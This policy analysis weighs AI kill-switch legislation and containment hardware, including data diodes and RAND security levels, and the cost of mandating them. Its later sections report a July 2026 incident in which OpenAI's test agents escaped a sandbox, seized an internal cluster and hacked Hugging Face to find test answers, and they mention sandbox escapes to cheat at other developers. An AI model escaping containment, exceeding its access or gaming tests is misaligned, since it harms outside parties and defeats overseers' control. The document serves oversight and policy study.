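A developer can usually stop a deployed model with software and staff. Dedicated equipment matters when the model may have interfered with the software that controls it. Containment (confining a model to a closed system) is needed because a developer cannot switch off a copy that has escaped or been stolen, and it also takes equipment. The AI Kill Switch Act is mainly about shutdown, but most of the expensive hardware is for containment.

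### Stopping a model that runs in many buildings

A popular model runs as many identical copies. Each copy is a set of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, loaded onto chips in a data centre. Some of these data centres may belong to cloud companies that resell access to the model. A request goes first to a gateway, a group of servers that checks the customer's account and passes the request to a copy with spare capacity. To stop the model completely, the developer has to close every gateway and shut down every copy. It therefore needs an up-to-date list of both and the cooperation of any cloud companies involved.

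The developer can also take smaller steps:

| Measure | How the developer does it | Dedicated equipment | What dependent services lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refuse new requests** | Closes the gateways | None | All new answers, though work under way may finish |
| **Cut users off** | Cancels their account keys | None | Service for those customers only |
| **Reduce computing power** | Assigns fewer chips to the model | None | Speed, and some requests at busy times |
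| **Disable tools** | Withdraws access to web browsers, code or payment systems | None, if the software controls are intact | Any task in which the model has to act |
| **Shut down every copy** | Ends the running programs, or cuts network links and power | Separate control network and remote power switches, if the software may be compromised | Everything, including unfinished work |

A model that can break into another company's computers might also break into the computers that run the software controls. A cautious operator would therefore also want switches that can disconnect cables or cut the power, operated over a network that the model cannot reach. Cutting the power works whatever the model has done to the software, but it also erases the chips' working memory, which may hold the best evidence of what went wrong.

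Anthropic's suspension of its newest models in June 2026 shows that smaller steps also need preparation. The Commerce Department had restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only for foreign nationals. Roll Call reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Better identity records, which need no special hardware, would have let American users keep their access.

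TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that when a model is shut down, businesses lose the products they have built on it. A business could switch to a rival developer's model if the rival had enough spare chips, but instructions written for one model often need reworking for another. The original developer could instead move customers to an earlier version of the same model. This is quicker, but that version may have the same fault. A shutdown could also interrupt a software agent halfway through a task, for example after it has paid for an order but before it has recorded the payment.

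### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, has the two thresholds described earlier, $100 million in training costs and $500 million in annual revenue. It covers only companies that offer their system to outsiders and exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses. The Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year.

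Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the model down. The department would also have to consider requiring a graduated system, in which a company responds to a credible risk by slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to a backup.

The department could issue an emergency order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these would count:

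- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- unintended conduct by the model that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, which means that the model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

If Congress regards 10 deaths and $100 million as equally serious, it values each death at $10 million, less than the Transportation Department's $14.2 million. The other three triggers require no harm, so the department could act before anyone was hurt.

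An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would carry it out itself, and according to Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, officials would get neither direct access to the company's servers nor a universal switch. The company would also have to preserve the weights and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. A wrongly stopped model could therefore be out of use for a week before an answer was due. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of its issue.

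Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger fine may still be too small to deter the largest developers. If a model earns more than about $7.3 billion a year, its developer would lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would pay in fines. A model that earns $20 billion a year, for example, brings in about $55 million a day. The department could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court order would be harder to treat as a business expense than a fine would be.

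### The breach that the bill may not cover

The sponsors' press release, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says the bill addresses problems caused when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face. But the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its models' involvement, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

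That may explain why the bill's text fits the incident poorly. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". In red-teaming, people act as attackers to find a system's flaws, and OpenAI's models were being tested for their hacking abilities. One of the models was also unreleased, whereas the bill covers systems that a company offers to outsiders. Broadband Breakfast and Anadolu both question whether the bill would have applied.

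The department could argue that it would, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the models had left theirs by the time they reached Hugging Face. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and the developer could reply that the evaluation was still running. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence to cover any test whose effects reach an outside computer.

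The bill's exclusion of systems not offered to outsiders could become more important. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) predicts that developers will get a growing share of a model's value from using it for their own research instead of selling access. A developer could then run its most capable model on thousands of chips for months, and the bill would not require it to be able to shut the model down.

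### Prospects in Congress

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January, after which he would have to introduce the bill again. PolicyRisk, a legislative tracker, lists ten members who joined Lieu and Moran as sponsors in September and October, nine of them Democrats.

Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) reported in September that the Louisiana Republican was planning a similar measure in the Senate, with no timetable for a vote. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Lieu will join the House leadership. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in early December on which ideas should go into final legislation. The law firm Crowell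 & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), also considers the timing uncertain because a Republican president would still have to sign any bill.

### Would a legal duty make shutdown more reliable?

Lieu and his supporters argue that no law guarantees that developers can stop their most powerful models. His office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring developers to have this ability. Mark Beall, who runs the advocacy group AI Policy Network, adds a commercial argument: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." He expects that developers able to shut down their models will release products sooner and win customers that their rivals cannot.

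If Beall is right, developers already have a reason to build the switch, so requiring it brings less benefit. The same difficulty arose with automatic braking, which railway companies had planned to install. The case for a mandate is stronger for precautions that customers do not see, such as a control network that would still work if the model resisted. The bill would also give the government a clearer procedure for stopping a model than the export controls it used in June.

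Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the duty could make firms less careful. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he predicts that developers would do only the legal minimum, producing "a sort of false baseline of safety". This would be a loss only if firms would otherwise do more, and he offers no evidence of that. But the bill's wording gives him some support. It sets no time limit for a shutdown beyond "as soon as practicable", requires no practice drills and makes the department's technical standards voluntary. A developer could probably comply with a gateway switch that nobody had tested against a hostile model. The department could close this gap by using its rules, which it would have to renew every year, to require unannounced drills with a time limit.

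Thierer also doubts that the government could act fast enough to stop a cyberattack, and the events of July support him. OpenAI identified the models as its own five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and until then officials would not have known which company to order to stop. The bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident. An emergency order would be more useful against a model that went on causing harm for weeks. Thierer also worries that officials might abuse the power and that American developers might fall behind foreign rivals.

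In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Frazier (2026) and co-author Lisa Klaassen ask who would give the order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The bill is fairly clear on the first question. The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. No judge would have to approve the order in advance.

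The bill requires the Secretary to determine that an incident has occurred but sets no standard of proof. Read literally, "loss of control" could include an ordinary software fault, such as a hospital scheduling system that ignores an instruction. Concealment of an "intention" would be even harder to prove. Nat Purser, who works on policy for an institute that promotes AI audits, told AP that it is becoming harder to understand why models do what they do. Most of the evidence would be in the developer's records, so officials might have to rely on the developer for the evidence they need to order its product shut down.

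### Containment networks

A shutdown order works only on copies that the developer controls. Closing the gateways will not stop a copy if a thief has stolen the weights, the model has copied them to an outside server, or the developer has published them. Containment equipment makes theft and self-copying less likely, and it can also keep a dangerous test from affecting anyone outside.

An isolated test network has no connection to the internet or to the developer's other systems. Engineers fill it with imitation websites and computers for the model to attack. Isolation is simple in principle, but many tests need outside software or data, and the model could escape through any connection that engineers allow for this purpose.

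Where some traffic has to leave, equipment at the boundary can block everything except approved types. A data diode goes further by physically letting data travel in only one direction. An operator can also limit how fast data leaves. Frontier models take up terabytes of storage, while a page of text takes up a few kilobytes, so a slow connection hinders a thief much more than a researcher. At 10 kilobytes a second, a 2-terabyte model would take more than six years to leak, but the connection could still carry about 2,500 tokens (word fragments) a second, enough for a small research team.

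The limit works less well for a public service. A service that produces a million tokens a second needs about 4 megabytes a second, and at that speed an attacker who controlled the whole connection could steal the model in under six days. The developer would have to rely more on monitoring. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, warns in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* that the monitoring tools companies normally use may not cope with the volume of data in an AI cluster, and that stopping the cluster to investigate an alarm wastes valuable computing time.

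### RAND's five security levels

The research organisation RAND (2024) defined five levels of protection for model weights, each matched to a stronger attacker. Level 1 should stop amateurs, Level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and Level 3 criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies, and Level 5 could plausibly stop even their top-priority operations. The researchers asked 32 experts in interviews which kinds of attacker could carry out each known method of theft. The ratings are rough averages of the experts' opinions, which sometimes differed sharply.

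A later RAND report, on protecting the research ideas behind models, found that measures at the lower security levels are close to industry best practice, which most frontier developers may already follow. A mandate for those levels might therefore change little. Level 5 is much more demanding because it is meant to protect against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

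The most detailed plan for Level 5 is a draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI developers and data-centre operators. It places the whole development network behind an air gap, with no outside connection. Inside the network, the weights stay in smaller enclaves that run only approved code and physically limit outgoing data. The buildings need entrances that admit one person at a time and shielding against stray radio signals, which can reveal what a computer is doing. Two people must approve critical operations.

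Under these rules, each enclave has to fit inside one building, and any transfer too large for the outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make training across several sites infeasible. They left measures specific to misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, for a later version. They expect defences against foreign spies to work against such models too, because both may try to steal weights from the inside.

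RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a separate type of building for running finished models at Level 5. The design divides the system into sealed parts, connects them with data diodes and uses mathematical proofs to check the most important components. RAND says developers could build one now with proven technology. But because the software is fixed and the connections are limited, a company could not easily run a public chatbot from such a building, and RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and trial projects.

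### What containment might cost

There seems to be no public estimate of the cost of building a data centre to Level 5 or retrofitting an existing one. The available figures are for ordinary AI data centres, so they indicate only the rough scale of the cost.

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run. An hour of idle time therefore costs about $970,000, and 100 false alarms a year that each stopped the whole building for an hour would waste about $97 million. If containment equipment raised the yearly cost by 5%, it would add $425 million. In the earlier example of a 2% yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster, even removing the risk completely would save only $200 million a year.

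Containing only the most dangerous work would cost far less. At the same rate, a 20-megawatt test centre would cost about $170 million a year, although small sites usually cost more per megawatt. Equipment that added 5% would cost $8.5 million a year, and a reduction of less than a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of that disaster would be enough to justify it. A regulator could reasonably start with test centres and the buildings that store the most sensitive weights.

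GIXtools' *Moving AI workloads off the cloud?* puts the cost of retrofitting a building at $4 million to $8 million per megawatt, or $400 million to $800 million for a 100-megawatt site. That figure covers preparing the building for AI work, which can include liquid cooling, so it is a poor guide to the cost of security. A security retrofit might also provide less protection than a new building. Thiergart and colleagues warn that operators cannot add many of the Level 5 features at short notice, and Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, see "limited upside" in adding controls to a general-purpose design. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* finds it simpler and more cost-effective to include security from the start.

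Waiting for a secure design is also expensive. Phillips-Robins et al. estimate in *The Compute Coalition* that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost its owner more than $500 million over the building's life. If the loss is proportional to the delay, a security requirement that held up construction by three months would cost about $125 million, not counting equipment.

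A mandate would also need a settled standard, which does not yet exist. The Task Force's standard is version 0.1, and *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), from the federal standards institute NIST, is an initial draft. In May 2025 Thiergart hoped to make Level 5 possible for American developers within three years, and the Task Force now aims for 2028 or 2029. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop the necessary hardware, software, buildings and staff procedures. If the programme included trial buildings, it could also produce the cost figures that a regulator lacks. Developers are already committing hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres that, in IAPS's view, are not on track to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

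## How the cost of a mandate is estimated

The main costs of safety hardware are design, installation, operation, performance overhead, delay and lost sales. A chipmaker could find some of these figures in its own accounts, but nobody can know how many sales a rule will prevent until customers have reacted to it.

| Cost | What it includes | Who has the best data |
|---|---|---|
| **Design** | Engineers' time, test versions, security reviews | Chipmakers, though outside engineers can price a prototype |
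| **Installation** | Parts, assembly, work inside data centres | Chipmakers, server makers and data-centre operators |
| **Operation** | Staff, inspections, repairs, replacement of keys | Operators, and the regulator for its own inspectors |
| **Performance overhead** | Computing speed or capacity lost to the device | Chipmakers and large customers, who can test real workloads |
| **Delay** | Late product launches, idle buildings | Chipmakers and operators, mostly in private contracts |
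| **Lost sales** | Customers who buy elsewhere or not at all | Nobody in advance, though sales staff have the best clues |

An analyst first needs to know what the device must do. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* notes that solutions differ with the precision required and the power, performance and cost a buyer will accept. A check that identifies only the country should cost less than one that identifies the building.

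The analyst then leaves out whatever firms would have spent anyway. According to The Standard, the Chip Security Act could bring new compliance costs for Nvidia, which has already decided to make some foreign cloud companies use its tracking software. The expense of this requirement counts as a cost of the Act, and any smuggling it prevents counts as a benefit, only if Nvidia imposed it because Congress was about to act.

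The cost of lost sales is easy to exaggerate, because a company that loses a sale also avoids the expense of making the goods. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue after paying to make its products, so losing a $1 billion order would cost it about $750 million, or close to nothing if another customer bought the chips. Fears of lost sales are still plausible. According to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, industry executives say compulsory tracking would have a chilling effect on all export deals, and trade groups expect Chinese competitors to gain. Transformer describes Nvidia's related worry that foreign customers would stop trusting its products.

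Some of the lost sales would also be ones that Congress wants to prevent. The industry earns money from chips that later reach smugglers, and 100,000 of them at roughly $37,500 each bring in $3.75 billion. Losing that revenue would still be a real cost to the sellers.

A delayed sale costs much less than a lost one. If an inspection holds up $1 billion of chips for three months and the customer still buys them, the seller loses about $17 million at a 7% discount rate. The customer also loses three months' use of equipment that becomes outdated quickly.

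Ordinary regulatory analyses omit many of these costs. According to *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), American agencies assessing environmental rules routinely count equipment and its running costs. They rarely count the government's own monitoring and enforcement, and they do not usually count disrupted production, discouraged investment or slower innovation. In models of the whole economy, such indirect effects raise the long-run cost of regulation 30% to 50% above direct spending. But nobody has checked those models against real outcomes, and doing so may be impossible.

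### What a 1% slowdown could cost

For AI chips, performance overhead could easily be the largest cost. Nvidia (2026) reported $89.0 billion of data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026, or $356 billion a year at that rate. If a safety device reduced the performance of a year's chips by 1%, and performance is worth what customers pay for it, the loss would be about $3.6 billion.

This figure is an illustration based on one supplier's worldwide sales, and the 1% is an assumption. Data-centre revenue includes networking equipment as well as chips, which inflates the figure. The figure also leaves out chips from other makers and the electricity and buildings that a slower chip would waste, which lowers it.

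The device alone would be far cheaper. IAPS thought a software location check would cost less than $1 million for several years, and Petrie and Aarne put the design of a working flexHEG at $10 million to $100 million. The $3.6 billion is 36 times the top of that range. It would also recur with each year's chips, whereas most of the design work happens once, so spending more on design could save money overall. If an extra $100 million cut the overhead from 1% to 0.9%, it would save about $356 million on the first year's chips. Nvidia could afford the work, since it spent $7.1 billion on research and development in that quarter.

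A location check should cause almost none of this loss, because a chip needs very little time to answer an occasional ping. The illustration applies to devices that inspect or encrypt what a chip is doing. On the same sales, Petrie and Aarne's figure of 0.5% for encrypting a chip's network connection would mean a loss of about $1.8 billion, and their figure of 11% for encrypting its memory traffic would mean a loss of about $39 billion. Dedicated circuits might reduce these losses.

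The cost to customers can differ from the cost to society. Customers could make up for a 1% slowdown by buying about 1% more chips, for which they would pay Nvidia $3.6 billion. At its average margin, Nvidia would spend about $0.9 billion making those chips. Only that amount would count as a cost to society, because the other $2.7 billion would be a transfer from customers to Nvidia. But if factories were already making as many chips as they could, customers could not buy more and the world would have less computing power. In that case, $3.6 billion would be the better estimate of the cost to society.

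### Who supplies the figures

Because regulated firms know their own costs best, regulators depend on them for data. Harrington and colleagues describe how the EPA has sought cost figures through a trade association and used contractors who hire former employees of the industry. *Do Regulatory Agencies Overestimate the Compliance Costs of Their Regulations?*, a paper submitted to the White House budget office, objects that outsiders cannot verify much of this data because it is confidential, and that firms reporting their own costs have an incentive to give high estimates. In the chip industry, a regulator would also have very few companies to compare.

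A firm can overestimate the cost of a rule without being dishonest. Before the rule is final, the firm has little reason to pay engineers to find the cheapest way to comply, so its analyst may quote the price of equipment already on the market. If an agency's estimate is far too low, firms complain and the agency revises it, but nobody complains as loudly about an estimate that is far too high, so overestimates are less likely to be corrected. An agency that expects a lawsuit may also choose a high figure deliberately, because it is easier to defend in court.

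Firms sometimes have a reason to give low cost estimates instead. The chemical company DuPont owned patents on promising substitutes for CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, and may have seen the end of CFCs as a chance to gain customers. A chipmaker with a finished safety device could likewise welcome a mandate its rivals were not ready to meet.

Advocates of a mandate have the opposite bias from most firms and tend to price only the device. The CAIS Action Fund says location checks need "minimal technical change". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* cites a working prototype that a small team of software engineers built in a few weeks. Five engineers at $300,000 a year would cost about $173,000 for six weeks' work. The prototype is good evidence that the technique is cheap to develop, but its cost doesn't include the running costs of a national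 scheme or the effort of reassuring foreign customers.

### What the Congressional Budget Office counted

An official estimate for the Chip Security Act leaves out the main cost to exporters. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the budget effects of bills for Congress, expected the version that a House committee approved in March to cost the Commerce Department's export-control bureau $12 million over 2026–2031. The bureau would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at $240,000 a year each, to write the rules and reports, process licences and find unlicensed exporters. Congress would still have to provide the money.

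CBO must also report whether a bill imposes a mandate on private companies and whether the cost exceeds a yearly threshold, $214 million in 2026. It found that the bill would impose a mandate costing less than the threshold. The mandate only requires companies that make, sell or transfer the chips, but do not need a licence themselves, to give the department information on request. CBO expects them to have the information already.

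Companies that do need an export licence would bear the cost of the location checks, but CBO did not count that cost. The government already requires a licence for advanced AI chips and does not presume that it will approve an application. Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, which governs these estimates, a new condition on such a licence is not a mandate. The $12 million and the $214 million therefore both exclude what exporters would spend on equipment or audits and what they would lose in sales.

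CBO treated a sanctions bill differently in the same month. That bill would prohibit transactions that current law permits, so CBO (2026) counted any lost income or profit as the cost of the mandate. The distinction makes sense in law, but an exporter's financial loss is the same under either treatment.

The exporters' cost might still be modest, since the Chip Security Act covers only exports and could allow software or company declarations. A heavier device would cost more. At the sales level used in the illustration, a slowdown of just 0.06% would cost about $214 million.

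The June text from the House Rules Committee (2026) would require the Commerce Department to analyse the potential costs of the mechanisms and recommend a cost-effective set. The department would also have to consult private companies, so chipmakers would probably supply many of the figures.

### How past forecasts turned out

Government forecasts of regulatory costs have more often been too high than too low. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), the published version of the Harrington study, compared forecasts with later evidence for 28 rules, most of them on pollution or safety at work. Regulators overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for three. The study's working paper, which covered 25 of these comparisons, counted a forecast as accurate if the actual cost was within 25% of it or inside the agency's forecast range.

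The EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) often made accurate forecasts of unit costs, such as the cost of removing a tonne of pollution, and overestimates were about as common as underestimates. Total costs were lower than forecast partly because the rules achieved less than officials had expected.

Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to install a $200,000 filter each, at a total cost of $20 million. If only 60 comply, the total is $12 million, even though the agency got the filter's price right, and the public gets a much smaller improvement in air quality. After OSHA limited emissions from coke ovens in the 1970s, industry spent far less than forecast, in large part because many plants did not fully comply. A chip mandate could also cost less than forecast if an analyst assumed pings and the Commerce Department then accepted declarations instead.

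In other cases firms did find cheaper methods. Makers of vinyl chloride, a chemical used in plastics, had a new production process within a year of OSHA's rule, and their direct costs were 20% to 25% of the forecast. OSHA also overestimated the cost of the cotton dust limit that the Supreme Court upheld in 1981. It had counted too many affected workers, and the mills modernised to meet foreign competition, which reduced the dust at lower cost. Some forecasts were too high because the agency softened the rule without updating its figures.

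A later working paper, *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, reviewed ten surveys that compared cost forecasts with estimates made afterward. In every survey, most of the forecasts were higher than the later estimates. The paper also warns that comparing different rules, industries and periods is risky. If the surveys draw on the same few well-studied rules, they are also not independent tests.

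These studies do not justify cutting every cost forecast for AI hardware. Harrington and colleagues compared only direct costs, so their results do not show whether analysts would overestimate lost sales. Their sample also contained an unusually large share of rules that used fees or tradable permits, and regulators overestimated costs for seven of the eight. Such rules give firms more freedom to find the cheapest method than an equipment mandate does.

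Two mandates for specific safety equipment, however, cost more than forecast. A rule requiring an extra brake light on cars cost about twice the forecast. Harrington and colleagues left it out because they were studying environmental and workplace rules. Installing automatic braking on the railways cost about 50% more than the regulator's high estimate. Two cases prove little, but they resemble a chip mandate more closely than a limit on factory dust does.

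Harrington and colleagues cite research that found "pervasive and massive" cost growth in defence projects and in first-of-their-kind private projects. One reason is that planners choose among competing designs partly by estimated cost. Even if their estimates are right on average, the designs that look cheapest are more likely to be ones whose cost they have underestimated. A regulator choosing among untested secure enclosures would face the same problem.

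### When costs fall and when they rise

Cost usually falls as manufacturers make more of the same thing. In a simple learning model, each doubling of total output cuts the unit cost by a fixed share L:

Cost after n doublings = C × (1 − L)ⁿ

If a part costs $1,000 when a manufacturer has made 10,000 of them, and each doubling of total output cuts the cost by 15%, the cost falls to about $377 after six doublings, when the manufacturer has made 640,000. AI chips suit this kind of learning well because manufacturers make them in large numbers and redesign them often. Engineers can also use each new design to reduce the performance overhead.

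Retrofits offer less scope to cut costs through experience, because data centres differ and crews have to work around equipment already in use. The work can also require downtime, and a one-gigawatt data centre that loses about $970,000 for each idle hour would lose about $23 million in a day. A device fitted to an older chip also has fewer years in which to protect it. A $200 device costs $40 for each year of protection on a chip with five years of use left, but $200 on a chip with one year left. Software is an exception, and the Foundation for American Innovation expects that an update could add location checks to Nvidia chips already abroad.

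Extra time lowers the cost of a mandate only if firms use it to look for cheaper methods. Chemical companies worked intensively on substitutes for CFCs during the two years officials spent preparing the rules. From 1991 most new American cars with air conditioning used a refrigerant that nobody knew how to produce commercially in 1986. But the government then brought the deadline forward, which helps to explain why the EPA's revised 1988 forecast was too low. Delay does not always reduce costs. The EPA's vehicle inspection programme started long after its original 1992 deadline and still cost more per unit of pollution removed than the agency had forecast.

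A deadline is especially expensive if missing it stops sales. Under the 2025 version of the Chip Security Act, reproduced on Congress.wiki, a chipmaker that missed the 180-day deadline would have had to hold back its exports. Nvidia's data-centre sales are nearly $7 billion a week worldwide, so even a short interruption could have cost more than the checks.

Waiting also causes a loss, because the public goes without protection in the meantime. The device in the earlier example costs $60 million a year, and postponing it for a year would forgo $40 million in net benefit. If the extra year of design work cut the running cost to $50 million a year, the savings would take four years of operation to make up for that loss, before discounting. If it cut the cost by only $2 million a year, they would take 20 years, and the chips would be obsolete long before then.

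## Estimating the harm that equipment would prevent

The yearly benefit of a safety device is the product of three numbers:

Benefit = P × S × L

The yearly benefit of a device is P × S × L, where P is the chance of the harm in a given year without the device, S is the share of cases the device would stop, and L is the loss in each case. In the earlier example of a device that costs $60 million a year, P is 2%, S is 50% and L is $10 billion, so the benefit is $100 million a year.

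The formula multiplies its factors together, so an error in any one of them changes the estimated benefit by the same proportion, and several errors can compound. If each factor's true value could be anywhere from half to double its estimate, the benefit could be anywhere from $12.5 million to $800 million.

### How many fuel tanks would explode?

American aviation officials had to estimate all three factors after a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. On many airliners, air-conditioning equipment beneath the central tank warms the leftover fuel, producing vapour that a spark can ignite. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first ordered manufacturers and airlines to remove possible sources of sparks. *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) then dealt with the vapour and covered about 5,100 aircraft. Firms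 could choose their technique, but the FAA based its cost estimates on a system that replaces much of the oxygen in the tank with nitrogen.

The FAA estimated the benefit for passenger aircraft as follows:

1. Without any new precautions, there would be one explosion per 100 million flight hours. The aircraft would fly 364 million hours by 2042, so 3.64 of them would explode.
2. The earlier work on sparks would prevent half of these explosions, leaving 1.82.
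3. Aircraft with the new equipment would fly 303 million of the hours. The rule would therefore prevent 1.52 explosions, and the other 0.3 would happen on aircraft without it.
4. Each explosion would cost about $1 billion, including $292 million because frightened passengers would fly less.

At a 7% discount rate, the benefits came to $657 million and the costs to $1,012 million. The FAA estimated a 26% chance that the benefits would exceed the costs. The $657 million may be slightly too high, because the figure of 1.52 explosions seems to be based on equipment that never fails, whereas the FAA estimated elsewhere in the same document that the equipment is 95% effective.

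Airlines disputed the explosion rate. When the FAA proposed the rule in 2005, it assumed one explosion per 60 million flight hours and, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, expected nine in 50 years. In 2008 the airlines' trade body, the Air Transport Association, prepared a briefing for the White House's chief reviewer of regulations. *Briefing for Susan E. Dudley* pointed out that seven aircraft would already have exploded at the FAA's assumed rate. Only three had, in 420 million hours, or one per 140 million. The FAA accepted that its first figure was too high, but replied that safety work after 1996 had improved the recent record, so a simple average would understate the original risk. It settled on one per 100 million, the rate Boeing had suggested.

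The two sides disagreed more about how many explosions the earlier work would prevent. The FAA assumed 50%, and the airlines said 90%. Both cited the same study by Sandia National Laboratories. The Air Transport Association said Sandia had found a tenfold reduction in risk, while the FAA said Sandia had judged 50% reasonable and 75% too optimistic. The FAA also pointed to hazards that the earlier safety reviews had missed, such as a loose screw that could fall into a fuel pump's wiring. In 2006 a fuel tank exploded on a parked Boeing 727 in Bangalore because sleeves fitted to prevent sparks had worn out early.

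The table shows how the rule's benefits, in millions of dollars, depend on these two assumptions. The cost is $1,012 million in every case. The FAA calculated the first three figures in the middle row, and the others are its results scaled proportionally.

| Explosion rate before the earlier work | Earlier work prevents 25% | Prevents 50% | Prevents 75% | Prevents 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One per 60 million hours** | 1,648 | 1,095 | 550 | 219 |
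| **One per 100 million hours** | 989 | 657 | 330 | 131 |
| **One per 140 million hours** | 706 | 469 | 236 | 94 |

The highest benefit estimate is more than 17 times the lowest, and only two of the twelve estimates exceed the cost. The rule would have passed if the FAA had kept its original explosion rate and left its other final assumptions unchanged.

The average loss per explosion was also disputed. An explosion in flight would cost an average of $841 million in deaths and damage, but one on the ground only $115 million. The FAA used an engineering model to estimate that 80% of explosions would happen in flight, which made the overall average $696 million. Two of the three actual explosions had happened on the ground, and if that pattern continued, the average would be about $357 million. The FAA reasonably answered that three accidents were too few to establish a pattern.

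The FAA adopted the rule despite the negative result, arguing that preventing the loss of one aircraft with 190 people on board by 2012 would be worth more than the rule's entire cost. That is true, but the FAA's own forecast made such an early success unlikely. Experience may never show whether the rule was worthwhile, because even if 1.82 explosions were expected without it, there would still be about a 16% chance of none by 2042.

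### What would have stopped the Hugging Face breach?

For frontier AI, the most detailed evidence about both the danger and the equipment comes from the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on a computer) try to break into software. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access, but they could fetch software from an internal server that was connected to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exploited flaws in that server to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

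A location check would not have helped prevent the breach, and a chip that verified its workload would have recorded an authorised test. A training cap would have stopped the main model only if regulators had set it very low, because the model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved.

OpenAI already had the means to shut the test down. OpenAI's technical report describes an alarm on 27 June, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using the server as a message board. On-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. After an outage and another alarm in early July, OpenAI took the server offline and rebuilt it, then restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents regained internet access the next day. OpenAI began stopping the test only after a further alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

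A more reliable switch would have made no difference on 27 June, because the staff had decided not to use the one they had, but an automatic cut-off might have helped. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and it is working towards shutdowns that need no human decision.

An isolated test network is the most promising of the proposed devices. If engineers had copied the necessary software onto it beforehand and left it with no outside connection, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face. They could still have exchanged messages and attacked other computers on the same network. OpenAI's agents did take control of an internal research cluster.

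Software might have been enough, though. OpenAI says its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. It had similar monitors at the time but did not run them on this test. It has since used what it learned from the breach to make the monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so they may do less well against an unfamiliar attack.

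Most of this account comes from OpenAI itself. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the 27 June alarm and the 19 July detection, the events most relevant to a shutdown device.

### From test incidents to disasters

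The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports similar incidents at other developers. Anthropic has disclosed cases of agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to the article. An isolated network could contain agents that try to escape, but it wouldn't prevent cheating inside the test.

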